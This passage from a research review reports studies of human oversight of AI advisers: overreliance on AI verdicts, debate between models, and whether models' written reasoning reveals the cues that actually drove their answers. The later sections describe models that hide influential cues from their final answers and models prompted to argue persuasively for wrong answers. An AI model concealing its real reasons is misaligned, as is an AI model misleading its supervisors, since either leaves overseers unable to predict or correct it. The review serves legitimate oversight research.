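The two simpler displays also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. By the same conversion, seeing the verdict with a confidence score lowered it by about 9 points. Seeing the verdict alone lowered it by between 4 and 8 points, which was not statistically significant. These estimates are too close to show that adding the score lowered accuracy further, but the score didn't protect workers from the AI's mistakes, even though it was never above 62% on these sentences and they could have taken that as a warning.

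It's less certain that quotations are harmless when the AI is wrong. The AI was wrong on only about 110 of the 280 sentences, so a five-point loss would be hard to detect. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with retrieved passages in an earlier fact-checking experiment, and Jain and colleagues report that showing people the passages avoided overreliance there too.

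### How an average hides overreliance

The full output raised accuracy by 14.7 points on the 60.5% of sentences where the AI was right and lowered it by 16.5 points on the other 39.5%. Weighted by those shares, the two effects give a net gain of about 2.4 points. A trial that reported only overall accuracy, which rose from 67.3% to 69.8%, would have found the full output mildly helpful. The calculation is like the earlier one for learning and unlearning opportunities, except that it sorts cases only by whether the adviser was right.

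If people reacted to the display in the same way when the AI was right 90% of the time, their average accuracy would rise from 70.3% to 81.9%. But they would still reach the right answer in only 45% of the cases that the AI got wrong, compared with 61.5% if they had worked alone. They would also be less accurate overall than the AI on its own. A more accurate AI therefore makes an explanation look better in the averages even if the supervisor catches no more of the AI's errors.

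Fok and Weld object to judging a person's reliance on an AI by how each case turned out. Someone who is right 60% of the time is sensible to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the AI turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would ask whether she deferred when she could expect the AI to do better than she would. This is a fair objection to blaming her for every wrong answer she accepts. But on the 280 sentences, the workers were more accurate working alone than the AI was, so deferring to it was a bad policy by this standard too.

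### Pay and practice

Jain and colleagues also offered some workers a bonus of an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Among workers without help, accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But workers who saw the full output still did significantly worse on those sentences than workers without help, so the bonus didn't eliminate their overreliance.

Jain and colleagues tested a system that accepted the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the workers' majority vote. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. The combined system was right 89.3% of the time with unassisted workers and 91.3% with workers who saw search results and quotations.

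Most of that 2-point difference may have come from practice rather than from the quotations. The 91.3% came from a later round that was open to people who had already taken part. In a third round, with experienced workers in every group, the combined system was right 90.3% of the time without help and 90.5% with quotations. By then the full output with a confidence score had become harmful, lowering individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably overstates the combined system's accuracy a little.

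### Doctors with a biased adviser

Unlike fact-checkers, doctors reading a chest X-ray usually can't look up the answer. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would protect them from a bad AI model. Their randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, involved 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible.

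Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from a systematically biased one. The explanations highlighted the areas of the X-ray that the model had used most, as Michigan Engineering describes. Without any AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A news summary, *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, gives the changes from that baseline:

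| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points that the clinicians had lost, and chance could easily account for that. The University of Michigan notes that the highlights clearly showed the model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who could see these highlights still did hardly any better than those who saw only the model's prediction.

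Other medical studies also found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when the system also highlighted parts of the scan. The gain from adding highlights was not statistically significant. The review gives only averages for this experiment, so the pattern in the fact-checking figures could also be present here without being visible in the 88.5%. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* cites a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, in which explanations didn't protect users from deliberately poor advice.

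### Explanations that a person can verify

Fok and Weld argue that explanations often fail because they help someone decide only to the extent that they let her verify the answer. Suppose an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze. A person who sees only this answer has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the path, she can trace it in seconds. If the path runs through a wall, she can ignore it and solve the maze herself.

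Even a very poor adviser can help in this way. In another of their examples, a person labels 80% of pictures correctly and an AI only 10%, but she can always tell when the AI is right. She accepts those answers and labels the rest herself, so she is right about 10% of the pictures plus 80% of the remaining 90%, or 82% in total.

Whether an explanation lets the reader check an AI's answer depends more on the question than on the form of the explanation. If an AI highlights a line in a trusted encyclopedia saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, that line is enough to check the answer. If it highlights the enthusiastic opening of a film review, the reader can see why it called the review positive, but the review may go on to say that the film was terrible. Fok and Weld also think that, for a single decision, it matters little whether the explanation describes how the AI really reached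 its answer, since a path through a maze, for example, is valid however the AI found it.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer. In the five tests where it did, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three the explanation may have been unnecessary, as in the work by Bansal and colleagues. The split is remarkably clean, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had been published. They also say that verifiability is a matter of degree, so someone else might have classified some of the explanations differently.

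The medical trial mostly supports the theory, because a highlighted patch of an X-ray doesn't let a doctor confirm a diagnosis. Fok and Weld say an explanation can sometimes help by exposing a serious flaw, such as when a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. Jabbour's biased model visibly made much the same kind of mistake, so this exception may be less useful than they hoped.

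The fact-checking results are harder to explain. Workers who saw the full output had the same kinds of search results and quotations as those who saw only the evidence, so they could have checked the verdict, but they still overrelied on it more than anyone else. Apparently, an explanation that people could verify doesn't help if they don't check it.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) suggests that whether people engage with an AI's explanation depends on the effort required and the benefit to them. When the task was harder, people used the explanations and overrelied on the AI less than when they saw only its answer. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overreliance rose. Paying a bonus for good performance also reduced overreliance.

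This may be why removing the verdict helped the fact-checkers. Checking a sentence meant reading quotations and perhaps opening web pages, and removing the verdict took away the much quicker option of adopting it. But the bonus in the fact-checking experiment failed to reduce overreliance, which doesn't fit the theory. Perhaps those workers thought that following the AI was the surest way to earn the bonus.

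### Experiments with newer models

Two studies from 2026 tested explanations from more recent models. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the questions where the model was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Their accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. The results showed no sign of overreliance and little sign that the explanations helped people catch errors. The model was wrong on only about 76 of these questions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

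In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study and got a worse result. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including statements that might be deceptive and plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. In one condition, Anthropic's Sonnet model offered up to three candidate answers with short rationales. Shi and colleagues randomised the order of the candidates and hid the model's confidence, hoping to discourage deference.

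Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it. But on items that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. People corrected the model on about 500 items when working alone, but on only about 280 with its help. When the list ranked a wrong answer first and the right answer lower, people rarely chose the right one. On a set of questions about lying, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer in such cases chose the right one.

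In another condition, Google's Gemini divided each task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. This raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

For a safety team, the most worrying result is that people missed more unsafe plans when they saw a model's output. Working alone, they failed to recognise 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 18.8% when they saw Sonnet's candidates and 15.1% when they saw Gemini's subtasks. Seeing the output also made them better at recognising safe plans, which would partly offset the extra misses in an average across safe and unsafe plans.

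Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons don't establish cause. The models that advised people also couldn't search the web, whereas the versions used to decide which items counted as "wrong" could on two of the eight datasets. On one of those two, a fact-checking dataset, people who saw Sonnet's candidates were 26.3 points less accurate than people working alone. Some of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from bad advice rather than too much trust in good advice. Neither 2026 study tested showing people evidence without an answer, so the case for doing that still depends on experiments with older models.

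### Choosing what to show

If a supervisor can check an answer much faster than she could find it, she should see the answer together with whatever lets her check it. An AI reviewer that reports a fault, for example, can give her the steps to reproduce it. But when the AI reports that a system is safe, no list of steps can show that there are no faults. Similarly, a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that a maze has no way out.

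When the supervisor has useful evidence but no quick way to check the AI's verdict, the results favour showing her the evidence first and asking for her own verdict before she sees the AI's. The first screen should look the same whatever the AI concluded. If it left out the AI's verdict only when that verdict was "safe", she would soon learn that a missing verdict meant "safe".

Evidence can still mislead the supervisor, because the AI chose it. In the fact-checking experiment, accuracy was 68.7% with search results but no selected quotations, hardly better than with no help, so most of the benefit seems to have come from selecting the quotations. An AI that picked quotations badly, or chose them to support one side, might steer her without stating a verdict. She should also be able to run her own searches.

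Showing nothing is a reasonable choice for experienced people, at least until a trial finds a display that helps them. It also saves time, since every display that Jain and colleagues tested made workers slower. If the AI is more accurate than the supervisor on some type of case and she cannot check its answers, the organisation could accept them without her review, provided it can tolerate the errors, and save her time for other cases.

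Choosing those other cases by the AI's confidence worked for the fact-checker, but it may not work elsewhere. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone this way. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points worse than using either the people or the AI, whichever was more accurate. Before choosing cases this way, an organisation should use past cases to check that the AI is wrong more often when its confidence is low, and that its people do better than the AI on those low-confidence cases.

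An organisation that wants to know whether a display is a bad choice needs to measure the supervisor's accuracy with and without it, separately for cases the AI got right and cases the AI got wrong. The clearest warning is a fall in accuracy on cases the AI got wrong, even if average accuracy has risen. The organisation should also compare the supervisor's overall accuracy with the AI's, because a person who does better with help than without it may still do worse than the AI alone.

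Finding enough AI errors for such a trial is difficult. Jain and colleagues got about 110 sentences on which the AI was wrong by concentrating on cases where its confidence was low. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a random sample would need about 2,200 cases to contain as many. The organisers could include more of the AI's mistakes, but people who keep seeing mistakes may become warier than they would be in ordinary work, and the trial would then underestimate how much they overrely on the AI.

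## Having AI advisers argue opposing sides

A supervisor with one AI adviser sees only the evidence that the adviser picked. She could ask a second AI system to argue for the other answer, then decide between them. In one experiment, people without access to a story answered questions about it correctly 60% of the time by themselves, 78% of the time with one AI adviser and 88% of the time after a debate between two. Debate has helped less reliably when the advisers had no hidden text to quote from.

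### The procedure and the hope behind it

Most of the experiments follow roughly these steps:

1. The organisers give two AI systems a question and tell each to defend a different answer.
2. Each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. In later rounds, each can read and criticise what the other wrote.
4. A judge who knows less than they do reads the transcript and picks an answer.

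The judge can be a person or a weaker AI system. The debaters keep their sides and only the judge decides, unlike in the panels of models described earlier, where the models revise their answers and then vote.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question the system. In most experiments, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, it chooses which answer to defend. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

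Debate should favour the truth if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) puts it. Suppose one AI system claims that a filter stops every known attack. To refute this, its opponent needs only one attack that gets through, and the supervisor can run that attack herself. If lies are this easy to expose, a debater should do better by telling the truth. Economists make a similar argument for relying on competing interested parties.

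The opponent, rather than the supervisor, has to find the flaw and explain it at a level she can follow. She still has to recognise it when the opponent points it out.

### Stories that the judge hasn't read

The experiments from 2022 to 2024 mostly used questions about science-fiction stories several thousand words long, each with one right and one wrong answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers to argue for each answer and to pick out one to three supporting passages. The judges, 194 online workers, could look at the whole story but had only 90 seconds. Their accuracy depended slightly on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer:

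| What the judges saw | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The story | 63–70% |
| The story and the passages | 72–74% |
| The story, the passages and the arguments | 68–72% |

The judges benefited from the passages but not from the arguments. The writers had not replied to each other, so the team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The judges now had up to five minutes. They were right 72.2% of the time with both rounds of arguments and 74.8% with only the story and passages, a difference that chance could explain.

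Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, but debaters could reveal short quotations, which appeared in yellow to show they were word for word. Most of the debaters were students on a university debate team, though the researchers also tried GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument so that a model could select the most persuasive. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked whether it matched.

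| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The baselines for human judges are approximate. Michael and colleagues had no separate group of judges working alone, but in 91% of debates the judge's first estimate was within five percentage points of 50%. Khan and colleagues measured their 60% baseline on a separate set of 24 questions.

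Consultancy looks bad in this table partly because half of the consultants were defending wrong answers. Judges were right 60% of the time when the human consultant was dishonest, and the overall accuracy of 74% implies that they were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. At those rates, consultancy would have beaten debate's 84% if the consultant had defended the wrong answer less than one time in seven. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with a single unreliable assistant, which had not been told which side to take, did better than either the assistant or the people alone.

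When the adviser, GPT-4-Turbo, could read the story, it answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, more than the judges averaged after a debate in any row of the table. A supervisor who trusted it to report its answer honestly would have had no reason to hold a debate. Debate is for a supervisor who can't rely on that honesty, and these experiments show that it protects her better than questioning one dishonest adviser.

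### Why quotations matter

Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates in which the debaters could use only quotations or only arguments. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both and least accurate with arguments alone. Parrish's workers also did slightly better with passages alone than with passages and arguments. Without quotations, a debater on the wrong side could invent events in the story. With both, that debater could use the arguments to explain away inconvenient quotations.

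Much of the benefit in these experiments may therefore have come from the debaters finding a few useful lines in a long text that the judge couldn't read. Similarly, the fact-checkers in the previous section did best when they saw quotations without the AI's verdict.

A genuine quotation can still mislead if the adviser leaves out the line that contradicts it. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong in Khan's experiment, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence without being asked, but doesn't always. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater defending the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

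A supervisor reviewing long test logs could try a simpler version, in which one AI finds the lines that best support releasing the tested system and another finds those that best support stopping it. Software would check the lines, and neither AI would add commentary.

### When the judge can see everything

If a judge already has all the material, debaters can only help her reason about it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article, and software checked their quotations from it. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge and the debaters had the same information. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and four language models acted as judges.

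With a hidden article, debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate than it was alone. Giving the judge the article worked even better. On text questions without a hidden article, the results depended on the judge:

- GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters because it was the same model, also did worse.

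Debate still beat consultancy on these questions, but the consultant was again defending the wrong answer half of the time.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where a debater or consultant defended the answer it would have given on its own. In open consultancy, the judges were about equally likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, where an opponent argued the other side, they rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. Because most of the answers were right, open debate was no more accurate overall than open consultancy, and was sometimes less accurate.

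Some judges couldn't use the correct objections they were given. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw.

### Results with newer models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, a second copy acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker judge, shown the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was right.

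The measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table shows how many points the judge gained with a critic.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain over open consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
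| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be chance. In the first three pairs, the judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. These tasks suit debate unusually well, because a critic can name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through it.

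It is unclear how much the critic's reasons contributed. Almost all the gain came from its opening position, and the later rounds made no measurable difference. Since the critic was the better classifier wherever debate helped, a judge who adopted the critic's verdict without seeing its reasons might have done as well.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also tested people, with 507 participants across five experiments. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a recent Anthropic model. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then read a debate or questioned a consultant and chose again. There was no hidden text and no system for verifying quotations. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

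Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51% before and 49% after). This is some evidence that debate can help people even without hidden text, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started about 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, chance could easily explain a nine-point difference in final accuracy. Weighted votes by several judges were more accurate, rising from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after.

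GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be chance. Both models were far more accurate before reading a debate than the human judges were after reading one, so the humans would apparently have done better to ask either model for its answer, provided it answered honestly.

### What judges respond to

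A judge can benefit from a debate without following the arguments. If the debater with the right answer usually argues better, the judge can pick whichever side sounds stronger and still be right more often than she would be alone.

Michael's judges seem to have done something like this with GPT-4. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 apparently defended wrong answers so badly that the judges could tell they were wrong. Human consultants lied more skilfully, and a better AI system might too.

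Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker benefit from skilled debaters, and hardly any on text questions where no article was hidden from the judge. The models in both experiments were trained in ways that encouraged honesty, which may have made it harder for them to defend the wrong answer.

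A skilled argument may also reflect what a model believes instead of what is true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that, on questions with no right answer, models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their beliefs. If two copies of a model share a mistaken belief, the copy defending it may argue better, and a judge who goes by skill will then choose the wrong side.

Length affects judges as well. Khan and colleagues limited transcript length because AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. Among Parrish's workers, every 10 extra words in an argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long. More rounds of debate haven't reliably helped. In Khan's experiment, AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and Kenton and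 colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges' accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% depending on the story under debate. Judges who mainly cited physical evidence tended to be more accurate, though the sample was small. None of the kinds of reasoning identified in the study protected judges from the biases it examined.

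A supervisor can test her judges by having a stronger model argue for the wrong answer and a weaker model argue for the right one. If the judges usually side with the stronger model, they are responding to skill at arguing, and debate will protect them from error only when the better debater is defending the right answer.

### Comparisons to make before adopting debate

An organisation should try debate on past cases with known answers, alongside three simpler arrangements:

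- **The judge alone.** She should have the same documents as the debaters and as much time as reading a debate would take.
- **The adviser's bare answer.** This shows how accurate she would be if she always accepted it.
- **A one-sided argument.** The adviser should choose the answer it defends, as it would in ordinary use. If it has to defend the wrong answer half of the time, debate will look better than it is.

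Simply accepting the adviser's answer may be the hardest alternative for debate to beat. On Kenton's text questions without a hidden article, the debater's own answer was right 84% of the time. If a debate lets the supervisor reject half of the wrong answers, her accuracy rises by 8 percentage points, so she gains overall only if she wrongly rejects fewer than about 9.5% of the right ones. That limit would fall to about 2.6% if the adviser were right 95% of the time, and rise to a third if it were right 60% of the time.

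A safety team might accept more false alarms than that in return for catching half of the unsafe systems that the adviser approved.

The comparison with the bare answer assumes that the adviser will be as honest in use as it was in the trial. If the organisation doubts this, it should run a second trial in which the adviser is told to defend wrong answers as convincingly as it can. The adviser's bare answer is worthless in that trial, so debate only has to do better than the judge deciding alone. Debate may do worse than the bare answer in the first trial but better than the judge alone in the second, so the organisation then has to decide how likely such dishonesty is.

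## Checking that a stated reason is the real one

A supervisor who wants to predict an expert's next verdict, or to know what would change the current one, needs to know the reason that actually produced the current verdict. This isn't necessary in a debate, where the judge can use a good argument whether or not the debater believes it.

Suppose a safety reviewer calls a start-up's system unsafe and writes that it failed the credential test. Suppose also that she distrusts start-ups and would have called the system unsafe whatever the test showed. Most readers would find her rationale plausible, and it may be a sound argument, but it is not faithful. A supervisor who relies on it will wrongly expect her to approve the next start-up's system that passes the test. If she had written "I don't trust start-ups", her rationale would have been faithful but a weaker argument.

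### What people know about their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't observe what led them to a judgement, so they name whatever seems a likely cause. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

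In another study, by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job application in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the measured effects for ratings of her intelligence, but −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she would be and 0.11 for how flexible she would be. Outsiders who had only heard a summary of each detail guessed its effects about as accurately as the women reported them. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

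That is a good standard, but the study was a weak test of it. Each correlation rests on only five details, so a result of 0.11 is compatible with almost any true correlation. Each woman read only one version of the application, so the researchers could compare group averages but could not tell whether a particular woman's report matched her own judgement. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

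In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), each participant made 100 choices. The options were homes to rent or films to watch, each with nine listed attributes, such as size or quality of plot. The 100 choices were enough to estimate how much weight each person gave each attribute, and participants afterwards stated the weights they thought they had used. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers saw all of a participant's choices and earned more for accurate guesses. Their guesses correlated with the estimated weights at an average of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Participants were therefore more accurate than observers, which meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard.

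Many of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when they were excluded (0.75 and 0.82). The conditions favoured self-knowledge, because participants knew from the start to notice how they chose and had a list of every attribute in front of them, whereas nobody choosing stockings had position listed as a possible factor. People may therefore be good at ranking the factors they know they considered but poor at noticing others. Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured predicted who would do well.

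Professionals may also give accurate reasons by recalling rules from their training. Nisbett and Wilson suggest this explains why, in earlier studies, the weights that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists said they gave to different factors partly matched the weights they actually used. A supervisor can test whether a reviewer is doing this by asking a colleague to guess the reviewer's weights. If the guess is as accurate as the reviewer's own account, the supervisor has learned only what the profession teaches.

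### Inferring the weights from the verdicts

To find an expert's actual weights, the supervisor can vary the facts across a set of written cases, collect a verdict on each, and use regression to find the formula that best predicts the verdicts from the facts. Suppose the reviewer says that her judgement depends 60% on the credential test, 30% on whether there is a filter and 10% on who built the system. The supervisor gives her eight invented cases that cover every combination, and she reports these probabilities that the system is unsafe:

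| Case | Established company | Start-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed test, has filter | 18% | 48% |
| Failed test, has filter | 32% | 62% |
| Passed test, no filter | 42% | 72% |
| Failed test, no filter | 48% | 78% |

In a balanced set like this, a feature's regression weight is the average verdict with it minus the average without it. Start-ups average 65% and established companies 35%, so that feature is worth 30 points. A missing filter is worth 20 points and a failed test 10. As shares of the total, the weights look very different from what she said:

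| Feature | Stated weight | Inferred weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed credential test | 60% | 17% |
| No filter | 30% | 33% |
| Start-up | 10% | 50% |

If the supervisor applied the stated weights to the same 60-point range, starting from 20%, she would expect 26% for a start-up's system that has a filter and has passed a test. The reviewer gave it 48%.

The regression doesn't show that the reviewer is wrong to distrust start-ups, which may be riskier. It also doesn't show what she was thinking. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a plan for a study of doctors, acknowledges the same limit. The regression can find only the influences that somebody thought to vary. Past cases are harder to use than invented ones because, if start-ups usually fail the test, the regression can't easily separate the effect of being a start-up from the effect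 of failing the test.

The weights may also change with the question. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Irish family doctors judged the severity of chronic back pain cases and the patients' risk of future disability. Formulas of this kind accounted for 78% of the variation in the severity judgements and 71% in the disability judgements. The doctors gave more weight to current pain and mobility when judging severity, and more to the patient's motivation when judging future disability.

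### Cues that a model doesn't mention

The same regression works on an AI system, which can judge hundreds of invented cases without tiring. Most research on AI has used a simpler method, the hint test, which checks for one influence at a time. Researchers add a cue to a question, see whether it changes the model's answer, and check whether the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, mentions it. In an early version, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that cues such as a claim that an expert favoured a particular answer shifted models' answers without appearing in their explanations, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

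In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of cue on two models trained to reason before answering. Young reports that when a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young used the same six kinds of cue on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue, then again with cues pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a cue as influential if the model switched to the answer the cue favoured. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the cue.

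The models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The table gives the rates for the five cues that consisted of added text. The last column gives the rates from a second method, in which certain key phrases counted as acknowledgement and a panel of three models judged the remaining cases.

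| Cue | Cases | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgement | Acknowledged, by the second method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

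The professor's row shows how much the rate depends on what counts as acknowledgement. Presumably the models usually mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often classified their reasoning as not relying on him. Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's study, and Young attributes the difference partly to his more explicit cues. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the cue, since Young asked each question without a cue only once.

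A supervisor who sees only the final answer will miss most of these acknowledgements. By a rough keyword count, the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and never in its answers.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation that omits a cue may only be incomplete. Any short account of a model's computation has to leave things out. If a colleague's remark prompted the reviewer to look at the credential test, and the failed test convinced her, a rationale that omits the remark is incomplete but not false. This is a fair objection to calling the model dishonest, but the supervisor still can't predict what the model will do the next time a professor's opinion appears in a file.

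### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything, so there is no strong reason to expect its written reasoning to mention the professor. For a long calculation, though, the model may need to write out the steps to complete it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined this difference in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025).

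METR gave models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to decipher. A model that got the right answer had almost certainly used the clue. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

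This standard is looser than the hint test's. A model passed if its reasoning worked through the clue's arithmetic, even if it claimed that the numbers came from a dream. When METR required the model to mention the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even on hard clues. The researchers had also written an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, which the models otherwise often ignored, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often too.

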